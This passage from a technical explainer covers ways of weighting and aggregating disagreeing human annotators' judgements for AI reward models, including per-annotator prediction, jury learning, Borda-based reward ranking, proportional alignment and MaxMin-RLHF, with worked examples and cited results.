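3. Set everyone's knowledge to the maximum, leave their demographics unchanged, and predict their votes again.
4. Average the predictions, using survey weights to match the population, and compare the result with the actual one.

A small example shows how this differs from filtering. Suppose group A is 70% of the population and group B is 30%, and the sample has 80 annotators from A and 20 from B. Half of those in A and a quarter of those in B understand the medical facts behind a pair of responses. In A, 30% of informed and 20% of uninformed annotators prefer the first response. In B, the figures are 70% and 40%. Post-stratification alone gives the first response 32% support. Dropping the uninformed annotators leaves 40 people from A and five from B, and support is 34%. The enlightened estimate applies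 each group's informed rate to the whole group and weights by population, which gives 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 70% = 42%. B keeps its 30% weight, but the estimate of its informed view rests on five people.

This answers a common objection to giving knowledgeable voters more power, that knowledge tests favour already advantaged groups. *The Demographic Objection to Democracy* (2020) ranks eight voting systems from least to most influence for advantaged groups. It puts enlightened-preference voting first, ahead of ordinary elections, in which advantaged people are more likely to vote. A knowledge test also does not score people by their agreement with the majority, although whoever writes the questions still decides which knowledge counts.

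Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen applied the method to the UK's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. They used a 2017 survey that asked 2,067 people six knowledge questions, and 26% answered all six correctly. They estimated that 41.3% of a fully informed electorate would have voted Leave, compared with the actual 51.9%.

The main assumption is that informed and uninformed people with the same demographics would vote alike if they knew the same things. But people who follow politics closely may also differ in temperament, free time or interests, and the model would then count the effects of these differences as effects of knowledge. In a related objection, Ingham and Wiens argue in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy* that choosing voters for their observed competence will often produce a biased selection. Controlling for more traits reduces the problem but can hide part of the effect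 of knowledge. For example, knowledge may change which party a person supports, and holding party constant would remove that change from the estimate. When Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen also held party constant, the estimate for Leave rose only to 42.2%.

Other modelling choices matter more. In an earlier analysis of the same survey in *The Case for Modelled Democracy*, Ahlstrom-Vij (2022) estimated that full information would raise support for Remain among the respondents by 5.1 points, about half the later figure. Neither estimate can be checked directly, because no fully informed electorate exists.

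The method makes most sense for a developer when annotators want the same outcome but some misunderstand which response would achieve it. An annotator who prefers a response without realising that it recommends a dangerous dose would probably change her mind if she knew. Knowing more medicine is much less likely to change whether she prefers a blunt answer to a gentle one.

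## Predicting individual annotators or whole label distributions

Every scheme so far requires the developer to choose the weights before combining the labels. A developer can instead train a model to predict how each annotator would judge an item, including items the annotator never saw, and decide later whose predicted judgements count. A simpler option is to train a model to predict the whole label distribution.

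### One output per annotator

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, trained a shared model with a separate output for each annotator. The language model BERT turns a text into a list of 768 numbers, and a small layer for each annotator converts these numbers into probabilities for that person's label. If annotator *j* gave text *xᵢ* the label *yᵢⱼ*, the loss is

L = −Σ log pⱼ(yᵢⱼ | xᵢ)

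where the sum covers only the labels that exist. All the outputs use the same 768 numbers, so training on one person's labels can improve the predictions for everyone else.

The researchers tested the model on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech, with about three labels per post. The model predicted all 18 annotators' labels for each post and took a majority vote. These predicted votes matched the real annotators' majority with an F1 score of 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a model trained directly on majority labels. They raised fewer false alarms but missed more hate speech. Training a separate model for each annotator gave 53.5, because many annotators had labelled too few posts to train a model on their labels alone.

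Even so, these annotators had supplied about 4,800 labels each on average, far more than in most preference datasets. In a second dataset, on emotions in Reddit posts, 29 of the 82 annotators had fewer than 1,000 labels in the training set. On that dataset, the model did better than the majority-label version on only two of six emotions. Without those 29 annotators, it did better on four, though the differences were small.

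Annotators who label more items also have more influence over the shared part of the model, because the loss sums over all labels. Giving each annotator one vote at the end does not undo this.

If there are too few labels per person, a developer can pool similar people. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators by how often their labels agree and trains one output per cluster. In the invented pool, two members of the same group agree on 82% of items and two members of different groups on 56%, so clustering could separate A from B without demographic data. But everyone in a cluster gets the same prediction, so a person whose views fit no cluster gets the prediction for the nearest one.

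### Annotator identity or traits as an input

A model can also have a single output and take the annotator as part of its input. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023) represents each annotator by a list of numbers learned along with the rest of the model. With a large language model, the developer can write an identifier such as "annotator 72" above the text, or the annotator's age, sex or education. These traits allow a prediction for somebody who has never labelled anything, for whom an identifier would give the model no information.

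Predicting individuals can also remove random error. In the invented pool, no model can predict which items a member of group B will get wrong by accident, so a perfectly trained model gives a 90% probability that she picks B's answer on a divisive item. If the developer counts each person's more likely answer and weights the groups by population, support for B's answer is 30%, the true figure. Averaging the probabilities instead gives 34%, as post-stratification did. But counting only the more likely answer also records a full vote for B's answer from someone who is torn and would pick it 60% of the time.

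### Soft labels

A model trained on soft labels predicts what share of annotators will give each answer. If *q_k* is the share who chose answer *k* and *p_k* is the model's prediction, the usual loss is the cross-entropy

L = −Σₖ q_k log p_k

which is lowest when the predictions equal the shares. On a typical divisive item in the invented pool, 26% of votes go to B's answer. Predicting 26% gives a loss of 0.57, and predicting 5% gives 0.82. If the developer had replaced the votes with the majority's answer, the best prediction for B's answer would have been 0%.

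This loss equals the ordinary loss averaged over everyone who labelled the item. So a reward model trained on every vote for a preference pair is already learning from soft labels.

The developer can post-stratify the shares before training, so that the model learns 34% instead of 26%, but changing the weights later requires retraining. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) also object in *Jury Learning* that a distribution shows how many people disagree but not who they are or why. The table compares the three designs on a divisive item in the invented pool, assuming perfect training.

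| Design | What the model outputs | When the developer can set the weights |
|---|---|---|
| One output per annotator | 80 predictions that favour A's answer and 20 that favour B's | After training |
| Identity or traits as input | The same, or one prediction per demographic profile | After training |
| Soft labels | 26% support for B's answer | Before training |

### Personalized reward models

For preference pairs, the equivalent of predicting each annotator's labels is training a reward model for each person. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) explains the potential benefit as a game. A player picks one of two responses, and a randomly drawn user says whether she prefers it. In the invented example, the best choice on a divisive item is group A's answer, which pleases the user 66% of the time, counting random errors. Knowing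 the user's group before choosing can raise this to 90%.

Most annotators supply too few comparisons to train a whole reward model, so researchers build everyone's model from a few shared components. In the version by Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, annotator *i*'s reward is

rᵢ(x, y) = Σ_b wᵢ_b R_b(x, y)

where the *R_b* are scoring functions common to everybody and the *wᵢ_b* are that person's weights, which cannot be negative and add up to 1. Suppose one component scores A's answer 2.2 above B's, and another scores it 2.2 below. Someone with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 has a gap of 1.32 and picks A's answer 79% of the time. Someone with equal weights is indifferent. These weights describe what a person likes, whereas an annotator weight sets how much that person counts.

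Training finds the components and the personal weights together by minimizing

L = Σᵢ (1/Nᵢ) Σ −log σ(rᵢ(x, y_c) − rᵢ(x, y_r))

where the inner sum runs over annotator *i*'s *Nᵢ* pairs. Dividing by *Nᵢ* gives everyone equal influence on the shared components. For a new person, the developer keeps the components fixed and fits only the weights.

Bose and colleagues tested this on PRISM, with 643 people in training and another 643 as new users. On average, each person supplied fewer than four comparisons for fitting. The table shows how often each model predicted the preferred response in pairs it had not seen. PAL and VPL are earlier methods. PAL describes a person as a mixture of prototypes, and VPL compresses a person's comparisons into a numerical code.

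| Reward model | People in the training data | New people |
|---|---|---|
| Existing model, unchanged | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| One model trained on everyone's pairs | 64.0% | 61.0% |
| VPL | 64.6% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 70.8% | 59.0% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 71.0% |

A gain of ten points for new people is surprisingly large for so few comparisons. On a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, where Bose and colleagues had 50 comparisons from each new person, LoRe's advantage over a single model was only two to six points. Perhaps PRISM's participants differed more from one another, since they came from many countries and often discussed contentious subjects. The results are averages over people, so they do not show whether those with unusual tastes gained as much as everyone else.

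When LoRe has only a few components, training favours those that explain many people's choices, so a small group's taste may not have a component of its own. LoRe's weights also cannot be negative, so the model cannot describe a person's taste as the opposite of a common one.

Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between a model's loss on the training data and its loss on the whole population. The bound depends on how much the loss varies within each person's comparisons and how much its average varies between people. Collecting more comparisons per person reduces only the within-person part, so even unlimited data from a fixed set of annotators leaves some error. For a fixed budget, the bound is lowest when every comparison comes from a different randomly drawn person. However, developers can learn little about a person's weights from a single comparison, so fitting those weights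 requires at least a handful from each person.

### Rewards as distributions

Another kind of reward model gives each response a range of possible rewards instead of one score. In a simple version, the reward for each response follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *s*. If the rewards for the two responses vary independently, then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

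where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide curve can indicate a response that some people love and others hate, which a single score would hide.

One pair is not enough to measure the spread. A 74% vote for A's answer fits both a difference in means of 0.64 with a combined spread of 1 and a difference of 1.93 with a spread of 3. The model can distinguish these cases only from patterns across many pairs, and its estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. A bell curve also describes two opposed camps badly because it has only one peak. A model that predicts a probability for each of several reward levels can represent both camps, but like a soft-label model, it does not identify who belongs to them.

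### Jury learning

Personalized rewards let a chatbot give different answers to different users. A website that must either remove a comment or leave it up still needs one decision for everybody. Gordon and colleagues designed jury learning for such cases. They used 107,620 social media comments, each of which five annotators had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4, out of a pool of 17,280 people. The method has five steps:

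1. Train a model to predict every annotator's rating of any comment from the text, the annotator's identity and the annotator's demographic groups. The design borrows from recommender systems, which predict how a viewer will rate a film.
2. The developer chooses the composition of a jury, for example 12 seats with six women and six men.
3. For a new comment, the system fills the seats with randomly drawn annotators who fit the description and averages their predicted ratings.
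4. It repeats the draw to form 100 juries and reports the median of their averages. In the study, a result of 1 or more counted as toxic.
5. It also reports how many of the juries reached the opposite verdict.

Taking the median limits the effect of a few badly predicted annotators, but it does little to correct an error that affects a whole group, because that error appears in nearly every jury.

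Jury seats act as annotator weights, as they did in sortition. Suppose that in the invented pool, members of A rate a comment 0.6 and members of B rate it 2.4. A jury of ten that matches the pool has eight seats for A and two for B, and its mean rating is 0.96, so the comment stays up. If the jury instead matches the population, with seven seats for A and three for B, the mean rises to 1.14 and the comment comes down.

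The developer can make this change without collecting more labels or retraining the model. She can publish the composition so that others can challenge it, as Gordon and colleagues recommend, and vary it by subject, with more seats for women when a comment is about women. The method does not stop her from leaving a group out. She can also weight the predicted labels by competence, using a method such as MACE, as Davani and colleagues suggest. If she does so across the whole jury, B's members can lose influence for the same reason as before.

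To see what compositions people would choose, Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed 16 of them. On average, the share of non-white members in these juries was 2.9 times that in the original data, which was 74% white. The juries' verdicts differed from a standard classifier's on 13.6% of comments. On those comments, 46% of pairs of annotators' ratings conflicted, compared with 37% on the rest.

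Some of that 13.6% comes from differences in model design rather than the moderators' choices, because the standard classifier and the jury model would sometimes disagree even if they represented the same people. When they predicted the average rating of the ten people who had labelled a comment, the standard classifier was off by 0.41 points and the jury model by 0.27. The researchers do not report verdicts from a jury that matched the original data, so their results do not separate the two effects.

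### What predicts an individual's judgements

Jury learning uses both an annotator's identity and their demographic groups, and Gordon and colleagues measured how much each helped. The standard classifier's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.90 points on average, compared with 0.81 for a version of their model with group information alone and 0.61 for the full model. Knowing the individual therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement.

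Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, asked the reverse question, whether group information helps a model that already predicts each annotator separately. They used 5,002 annotators from the same dataset and started from the design with one output per annotator. They then added a layer for each demographic group between the shared model and these outputs, testing gender, age, education and sexual orientation in turn. As a control, they randomly assigned annotators to groups of the same sizes.

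The demographic layers produced no significant gain over either the original model or the random groups. For women, the F1 score was 62.2 without gender layers, 62.3 with them and 62.4 with random groups. Each annotator had supplied at least 20 labels, which apparently contained most of the information that the demographic groups could have added.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with a more capable language model. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on five tasks, in which a total of 2,614 annotators had judged texts for qualities such as politeness, offensiveness and safety. The model saw either the text alone or the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education, with an identifier for the annotator, or with both.

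When the annotators appeared in the training data, demographic profiles improved the predictions somewhat and annotator identifiers improved them much more. Adding profiles to the identifiers made no substantial difference. On the texts where annotators disagreed most, identifiers also brought the predicted label distributions closer to the real ones.

Profiles improved predictions mostly by identifying individual annotators. The gain was largest for annotators whose combination of traits nobody else shared, such as the only Asian man in his early forties with a graduate degree. Predictions for annotators with common profiles improved little or not at all. The same effect may explain part of the benefit that Gordon and colleagues found from group information, since their dataset recorded at least seven traits per person.

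For annotators who did not appear in the training data, neither profiles nor identifiers helped noticeably. This is a fair but inconclusive test of whether the model had learned how demographic traits relate to judgements, because the training sets contained between 86 and 1,036 annotators, and a model can learn little about a combination of traits from one or two people. The result by Barreto and colleagues suggests that more labels from those people would not make up for having so few of them. Most of the comparisons favour identifiers over demographics, but earlier work by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, which Orlikowski and colleagues discuss, found that demographics improved predictions and identifiers made them worse.

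### Why group averages can still matter

These findings are about individuals, but a trait that barely helps to predict individuals can still shift an average. Suppose 60% of men and 50% of women prefer the first of two responses, and the population is half men and half women. Guessing that each person prefers the first response is right 55% of the time, and knowing the person's sex does not improve the guess. But support for the first response will be 58% in a pool that is 80% men and 52% in a pool that is 80% women, and post-stratification corrects both figures to the population's 55%.

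Averages are also much easier to estimate. With 1,000 people of each sex, the standard error of each group's average is about 1.6 points, small enough to measure a ten-point difference reliably. The weak results for demographic prediction are therefore not a reason to avoid weighting a pool to match a population.

These findings are evidence against using a model's guess about a group in place of its members. If a pool contains nobody from group B, prompting a model with B's typical traits is unlikely to recover what B's members would have said. The findings also suggest that weighting on a few basic traits doesn't address most disagreement, because so much of it occurs between people with the same profile. Each stratum needs enough annotators to capture the disagreement within it.

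### Annotators who disagree are harder to predict

Predicting individual annotators seems to protect minority views, because each annotator keeps a separate output or identity. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this works equally well for all annotators by running 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets of text ratings. The algorithms include several versions of the one-output-per-annotator model, methods from recommender systems and simple averages.

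For each annotator, the researchers calculated how often other people gave a different label to the same text, and what share of the dataset's texts the annotator had not labelled. They then estimated how each measure related to prediction error, comparing annotators only with others in the same dataset and under the same algorithm. Prediction error is the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings, divided by the square of the scale's range.

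| Difference between annotators | Change in error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation more disagreement with others | +0.025 | 0.016 to 0.033 |
| One standard deviation more texts left unlabelled | +0.001 | −0.001 to 0.003 |

On a five-point scale, an increase of 0.025 adds 0.4 to the squared error. If the average annotator had a squared error of 1, an annotator two standard deviations more prone to disagree would have one of about 1.8. The relationship between disagreement and error held when the researchers left out any one family of algorithms and when they resampled the datasets.

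The amount of data each person supplied made no significant difference (p = 0.158), and even the upper end of the interval is only about an eighth of the estimated effect of disagreement. This is surprising given the trouble Davani and colleagues had with annotators who supplied few labels. But the study compared different people and did not test the effect of removing anyone's data. People who label a lot may differ from the rest in ways that hide a benefit, so the result does not show that collecting more labels from an annotator is useless.

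Careless annotators must account for part of the effect of disagreement, because someone who clicks at random disagrees with others and is impossible to predict. The datasets contain text ratings, not preference pairs, and none of the algorithms used demographic traits. Still, a model that shares information between annotators inherently tends to predict that an unusual person will answer like everyone else.

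Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset creators who want accurate models should write guidelines that increase agreement. This would help if annotators had misunderstood the task. But if annotators hold different views, such guidelines would improve the model's score by teaching annotators not to report those views.

In the invented pool, suppose a model predicts everyone's views correctly, except that it expects five of the 20 members of B to choose A's answer on divisive items. It is wrong about 5% of people on 40% of items, so 98% of its predictions are right. But after the developer gives B its full 30% of the weight, predicted support for B's answer on divisive items is 22.5% instead of 30%. Giving B the right number of jury seats doesn't correct this, because on average a quarter of B's jurors are predicted to vote with A.

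Modelling individuals can still be better than ignoring them. In Gordon and colleagues' data, the standard classifier's average error was 1.12 points for Black annotators and 0.87 for white annotators, while the jury model's was 0.65 and 0.60. But people who dissent within their own group can be badly predicted even when the group's average error is low. A developer can check for this by holding back some real labels from each annotator and comparing prediction errors between annotators who often disagree with their group and those who rarely do.

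The problem may be harder to fix when new people join. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) combines personalized reward models with a jury that votes on candidate responses. To keep up with changing values, the developer periodically recruits new annotators and fits their personal weights to the original components, which requires few resources. In tests with simulated annotators, the jury's composition substantially affected which response won. But if none of the original annotators had group B's taste, the components may be unable to express it. New members of B could then be on the jury while their reward models vote for responses that don't match their taste.

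## Turning weighted judgements into one decision

Correct weights do not by themselves protect a minority. In the invented pool, post-stratification gives group B its full 30% of the weight, but B still loses practically every divisive item under majority rule. The extra weight helps B only under an aggregation rule whose result depends on the size of the losing minority.

The table shows what happens on divisive items under five kinds of rule when A has 70% of the weight and B has 30%, leaving aside random errors.

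| Rule | What goes in | What comes out | What B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted majority | The weight behind each answer | One answer | Nothing |
| Weighted average, or soft label | The weight behind each answer | A share or score for each answer | 30% of the training signal, but possibly none of the outputs |
| Borda | Comparisons among all the candidate responses | A ranking | Nothing if there are two candidates, sometimes its favourite if there are more |
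| Proportional | Estimates of how many people favour each answer | A lottery or a list | About 30% of the outputs, or a place on a long enough list |
| Worst-off group first | A separate reward model for each group | The response or lottery with the highest minimum reward | 50% of the outputs if both groups care equally |

### Majority labels and averaged votes

A majority label is the same whether the vote was 51 to 49 or unanimous. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied posts on the border between hateful and merely offensive, and found that models trained on majority labels were overconfident about the posts that divided annotators. With three annotators per post, however, a two-to-one split may only mean that one person misread the post. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) modelled how each demographic group judges unsafe content and found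 that most groups would flag some samples that the majority vote labelled safe.

Training on the weighted votes themselves keeps B's support (34%, counting random errors) in the reward model, which scores A's answer only 0.66 higher. How often B's answer appears after training depends on how hard the developer optimises. In the ideal case that Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, training multiplies a response's original probability by e^(*βr*) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here *r* is the reward, and *β* is larger when the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weaker. If the starting model gives both answers equally often, B's answer appears 34% of the time when *β* is 1, 21% when it is 2 and 3.5% when it is 5, and never appears if the system always picks the highest-scoring answer.

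Votes also don't record how much each person cares. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose this benefits 80% of users by one unit each and harms the other 20% by ten units each. Users lose 1.2 units on average, although the vote is four to one in favour. Halpern and colleagues show that, in general, you cannot tell from comparisons which response has the higher average benefit. Ratings partly record how strongly people feel, which is how B could get a comment removed with three of the ten seats in the jury learning example.

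### Why reward models rank by Borda score

When a prompt has more than two candidate responses, an ideal reward model ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda score is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn candidate. If annotators are weighted, each one's chance of being drawn is proportional to their weight.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved the result for RLHF, though versions of it are much older. It assumes unlimited comparisons and a model flexible enough to give every response any score. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof:

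1. At the scores that minimise the Bradley–Terry loss, a small change in any one response's score *r(y)* makes no difference to the loss. This requires the average of σ(*r(y)* − *r(z)*) over the candidates *z* to equal the average share of annotators who prefer *y* to *z*.
2. The second average is *y*'s Borda score.
3. The first average depends on *y* only through *r(y)*, and it rises whenever *r(y)* rises.
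4. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward.

The model matches each response's average win rate, but it may get individual contests wrong. Suppose a share *p* of the weight belongs to people who rank three responses X > Y > Z, and the rest to people who rank them Y > Z > X. X gets *p* of the vote against each of the others, so its Borda score is *p*. Y gets 1 − *p* of the vote against X and all of it against Z, so its Borda score is 1 − *p*/2.

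| Share ranking X > Y > Z | Score of X | Score of Y | Score of Z | Borda winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 | Y |
| 66.7% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.17 | Tie |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.15 | X |

At 60%, a majority prefers X to both alternatives, but Y wins because nobody ranks it last. The fitted reward model scores Y 0.31 higher than X, so it predicts that 58% of annotators prefer Y to X, but only 40% do.

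A modest change in demographic weights can therefore change the winner. X wins when the first group, A, makes up 70% of the population and the second, B, makes up 30%. If the developer's target population were 35% B, Y would win. The change helps B only because A ranks Y, B's favourite, second. If A ranked Y last, X would win under both sets of weights.

Random errors that are equally common in every comparison don't affect the ranking. An error rate of 10%, for example, turns each score *s* into 0.1 + 0.8*s*, which keeps the scores in the same order. Adding a candidate can change the ranking, even if it is nearly identical to an existing one. With *p* at 70%, a near-copy of Z gives Y a second easy win, which raises Y's score to 0.77 and puts it ahead of X. Language models often produce several versions of the same answer, so this could easily happen. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy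 that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours.

Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training, which replaces Borda with the Copeland rule. Copeland ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, so X wins whenever *p* is above one half.

Real reward models also use the same parameters to score every response, so they may not reproduce the Borda ranking. If the score is a linear function of fixed features, the fitted model can rank one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) examines how much extra freedom each response's score would need to prevent this.

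### Population-proportional alignment

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, designed a method to give each response in proportion to the number of people who like it best. Pairwise votes don't reveal that number, but they do limit it. If 30% of people like Y best, Y must get at least 30% of the vote against every rival. The lowest vote share that response *i* gets against any rival, *uᵢ*, is therefore the most first-choice support it can have. The method gives each response with probability

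πᵢ = uᵢ / Σⱼ uⱼ

In the example with *p* at 70%, X's lowest share is 70%, Y's is 30% and Z's is zero, because everyone prefers Y to Z. The system outputs X 70% of the time and Y 30%, in proportion to the groups. Lowering *p* to 60% changes each percentage by ten points instead of switching the winner.

With more candidates, the limits usually add up to more than 1, and each response is guaranteed only its true share divided by the sum of the limits. Kim and colleagues prove that with *M* responses, no method based on pairwise votes can always guarantee more than 2/*M* of every group's share. They also prove that no rule can both guarantee proportionality and always choose a response that beats every other by majority vote. A developer can shift from the first aim toward the second by multiplying each *uᵢ* by e^(*βuᵢ*) and raising *β*.

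The proportionality score is the lowest ratio, across all responses, of how often the system gives a response to the share of people who like it best. A perfect score is 1. The first test used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. It compared the proportional method with ordinary RLHF and Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which looks for a policy that no other policy would beat in a vote. RLHF and NLHF both scored 0 for proportionality, but won 78% and 77% of comparisons with a randomly chosen film. The proportional method scored 0.49 but won only 60%.

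Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on three datasets. One contained simulated opinions about colours, and the other two contained preferences that GPT-4.1 generated about the expertise and style of responses.

| Data | Win rate over the original model, proportional method | Win rate, DPO | Proportionality, proportional method | Proportionality, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
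| Colours | 61.6% | 85.7% | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Expertise | 76.1% | 77.0% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Style | 84.0% | 84.8% | 0.50 | 0.38 |

These are weak results for a method designed to be proportional. On colours, at least one group's favourite appeared less than a tenth as often as it should have, and on expertise the method barely improved on DPO. GPT-4.1 classified the responses in the last two tests, which added noise. None of the language-model tests used human annotators, so it is unclear how much the method would help a real minority.

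### Leaderboards with room for minorities

A leaderboard can represent several groups without a lottery because people may try more than one model. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) calls the top *k* models locally stable if at most 1/*k* of users prefer any given model outside the list to every model on it. B's 30% of the weight would therefore guarantee it an acceptable model in a locally stable top four, but not in a top three. With its 20% share of the unweighted pool, B would need a top six.

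Suppose 60% of users rank six models from *a* to *f*, and 40% rank them in the opposite order. A Bradley–Terry leaderboard puts *a*, *b* and *c* on top, the three models the second group likes least. Haghtalab and colleagues construct another population that has identical pairwise votes, but where everyone's favourite is *a*, *b* or *c*. No rule based only on the pooled votes can distinguish these populations, however well the developer weights the votes.

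Their algorithm therefore asks each user for several comparisons. It chooses a few models, finds the users who are still poorly served, chooses more models for them, and repeats until the list is full. They prove that, for any excluded model, at most about 16/*k* of users prefer it to the whole list of *k* models. This bound is uninformative for lists of 16 or fewer, where 16/*k* is at least 100%, and the bound for a full ranking is at least four times looser.

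The algorithms did much better in simulations. The researchers took the top 20 models from LMArena, a website where users vote on pairs of anonymous models, and simulated users whose rankings clustered around the results for 20 categories of prompt. When users stayed close to their category's ranking, the Bradley–Terry ranking failed the stability test for the top four and top five. When they varied more, it failed only for the top five, and when they varied a great deal, it never failed. Both new ranking algorithms passed in every setting. So the ordinary leaderboard did fail, but only in a few cases, at least if differences between prompt categories are a good guide to differences between users.

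Haghtalab and colleagues' method chooses each comparison based on earlier answers, so a developer can't apply it directly to an existing dataset. Similar ideas could help choose a small set of reward models to represent many people, a problem that *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) studies.

### Averaging people's preference models

A developer who has fitted a model to each person can average the models instead of the votes. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) considers models that score an item by a weighted sum of its features. Each person's preferences can be drawn as an arrow, and items further in the arrow's direction score higher.

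The ordinary population-weighted average can leave a minority with no influence on the ranking. If the arrows for majority A and minority B have equal length and point in opposite directions, the average points in A's direction, and the resulting ranking disagrees with B on every pair of items.

The angular mean is instead the direction that minimises the weighted sum of squared angles to everyone's arrows. In this case, it lies 54° from A's arrow and 126° from B's. If items are spread evenly in all directions, two arrows an angle *θ* apart agree on a share 1 − *θ*/180° of pairs, so the ranking agrees with A on 70% of pairs and with B on 30%. Baharav and colleagues prove that, under this assumption about items, the angular mean's ranking agrees with every type of person, in the long run, on a share of pairs at least as large as that type's share of the population.

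This is less protection than it seems, because a coin toss would match B's preference on half of all pairs. The angular mean also reaches 30% here by relying partly on a feature that neither group cares about.

The researchers tested the method on preferences about self-driving cars, kidney allocation and food donations. People's views were similar enough that all five rules tested did about equally well. To create more disagreement, the researchers kept only the two features that best separated people in each dataset. The ordinary average then gave the worst-served person less than their share in two of the three datasets, while the angular mean gave that person at least their share in all three.

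But each of the 404 people in the kidney data was entitled to agreement on only 0.25% of pairs. With two features, the angular mean gave the worst-served person 3.3 times that, still less than 1% of pairs. Proportional Sequential Borda instead makes a new ranking for each batch of items by repeatedly choosing the Borda winner and then reducing the weight of the people who contributed to its score. It gave the worst-served person 76 times the entitlement, or about 19% of pairs. When people disagree strongly, using one fixed formula for every batch therefore gives the worst-served person much less agreement.

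### Favouring the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) ignores population shares when it makes the final choice. It fits a separate reward model to each group, then trains the language model to maximize the lowest average reward of any group. If groups A and B each gain one unit from their own answer and nothing from the other's, the best policy gives each answer half the time, whether B is 30% of the population or 3%.

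The motivation came partly from a test with film reviews in which a majority wanted positive text and a minority wanted concise text. Training with a single reward model produced very positive reviews but did not make them concise.

A small group still suffers from having little data. In a similar test in *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found that MaxMin-RLHF served the minority badly until the minority made up about 20% of the data. Post-stratification cannot fix this. Their method, like LoRe, learns shared components from everybody's comparisons, but it fits the weights to groups instead of individuals. It improved win rates by up to 20%.

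The rule also needs rewards that are comparable between groups, and preference pairs don't supply them. Adding a constant to all of B's scores has no effect on the votes, but it can change which group counts as worst off. One comparison per annotator is also not enough for this kind of rule, because an evenly split vote can reflect indifference or strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to tell these cases apart under certain conditions.

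A milder option is to maximise average welfare while keeping everyone above a minimum. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that this is equivalent to raising the weights of anyone who would otherwise fall below it. When they tested this on models of 2,387 annotators from Community Alignment, the minimum prevented the worst individual losses but lowered average welfare, and a small number of annotators accounted for the drop. Some of these annotators may have rare needs and others may have clicked carelessly, so the developer would need to check their labels before giving them more weight.

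A system that knows which groups its user belongs to can make different decisions for different users. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, designed a method that gives users different lotteries over responses and compares each group's welfare with what its own best fixed lottery would provide. This is a stronger aim than improving the lowest group's result, because that may leave other groups far below what they could have had. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group's best fixed lottery would have provided 1.08 times the welfare the group received, compared with 1.28 times under NLHF.

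### Mistakes, carelessness and strategic answers

Rules that protect minorities do so even when the minority is wrong. Suppose the divisive items are questions about drug doses and B is wrong. Majority rule never gives B's answer, while a proportional rule gives it 30% of the time and the worst-off rule gives it 50% of the time.

Random mistakes in votes can also affect the decision. In the example with X, Y and Z, if 10% of votes are mistaken, the options' lowest vote shares change from 70%, 30% and 0% to 66%, 34% and 10%. Population-proportional alignment then chooses Z 9% of the time, even though everyone prefers Y to Z. The Borda winner stays the same.

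Under the worst-off rule, carelessness can increase a group's influence. If A's annotators err 10% of the time and B's err 30%, the fitted reward gap between the two answers is 2.20 for A and 0.85 for B, so B appears to gain little even from its favourite answer. With each group's less-liked answer set to zero, the rule selects B's answer 72% of the time, because that equalises the groups' rewards. Correcting for each group's error rate first would avoid this.

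Proportional rules that choose a fixed number of winners can be unstable. *Robustness of Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules* (2026) finds that a minimal change in the votes can replace every winner under many such rules, whereas choosing the most popular candidates changes at most one winner. *Robustness Among Multiwinner Voting Rules* (2017) likewise finds that, of the rules it tested, a Borda-based rule was the most robust and proportional rules were the least.

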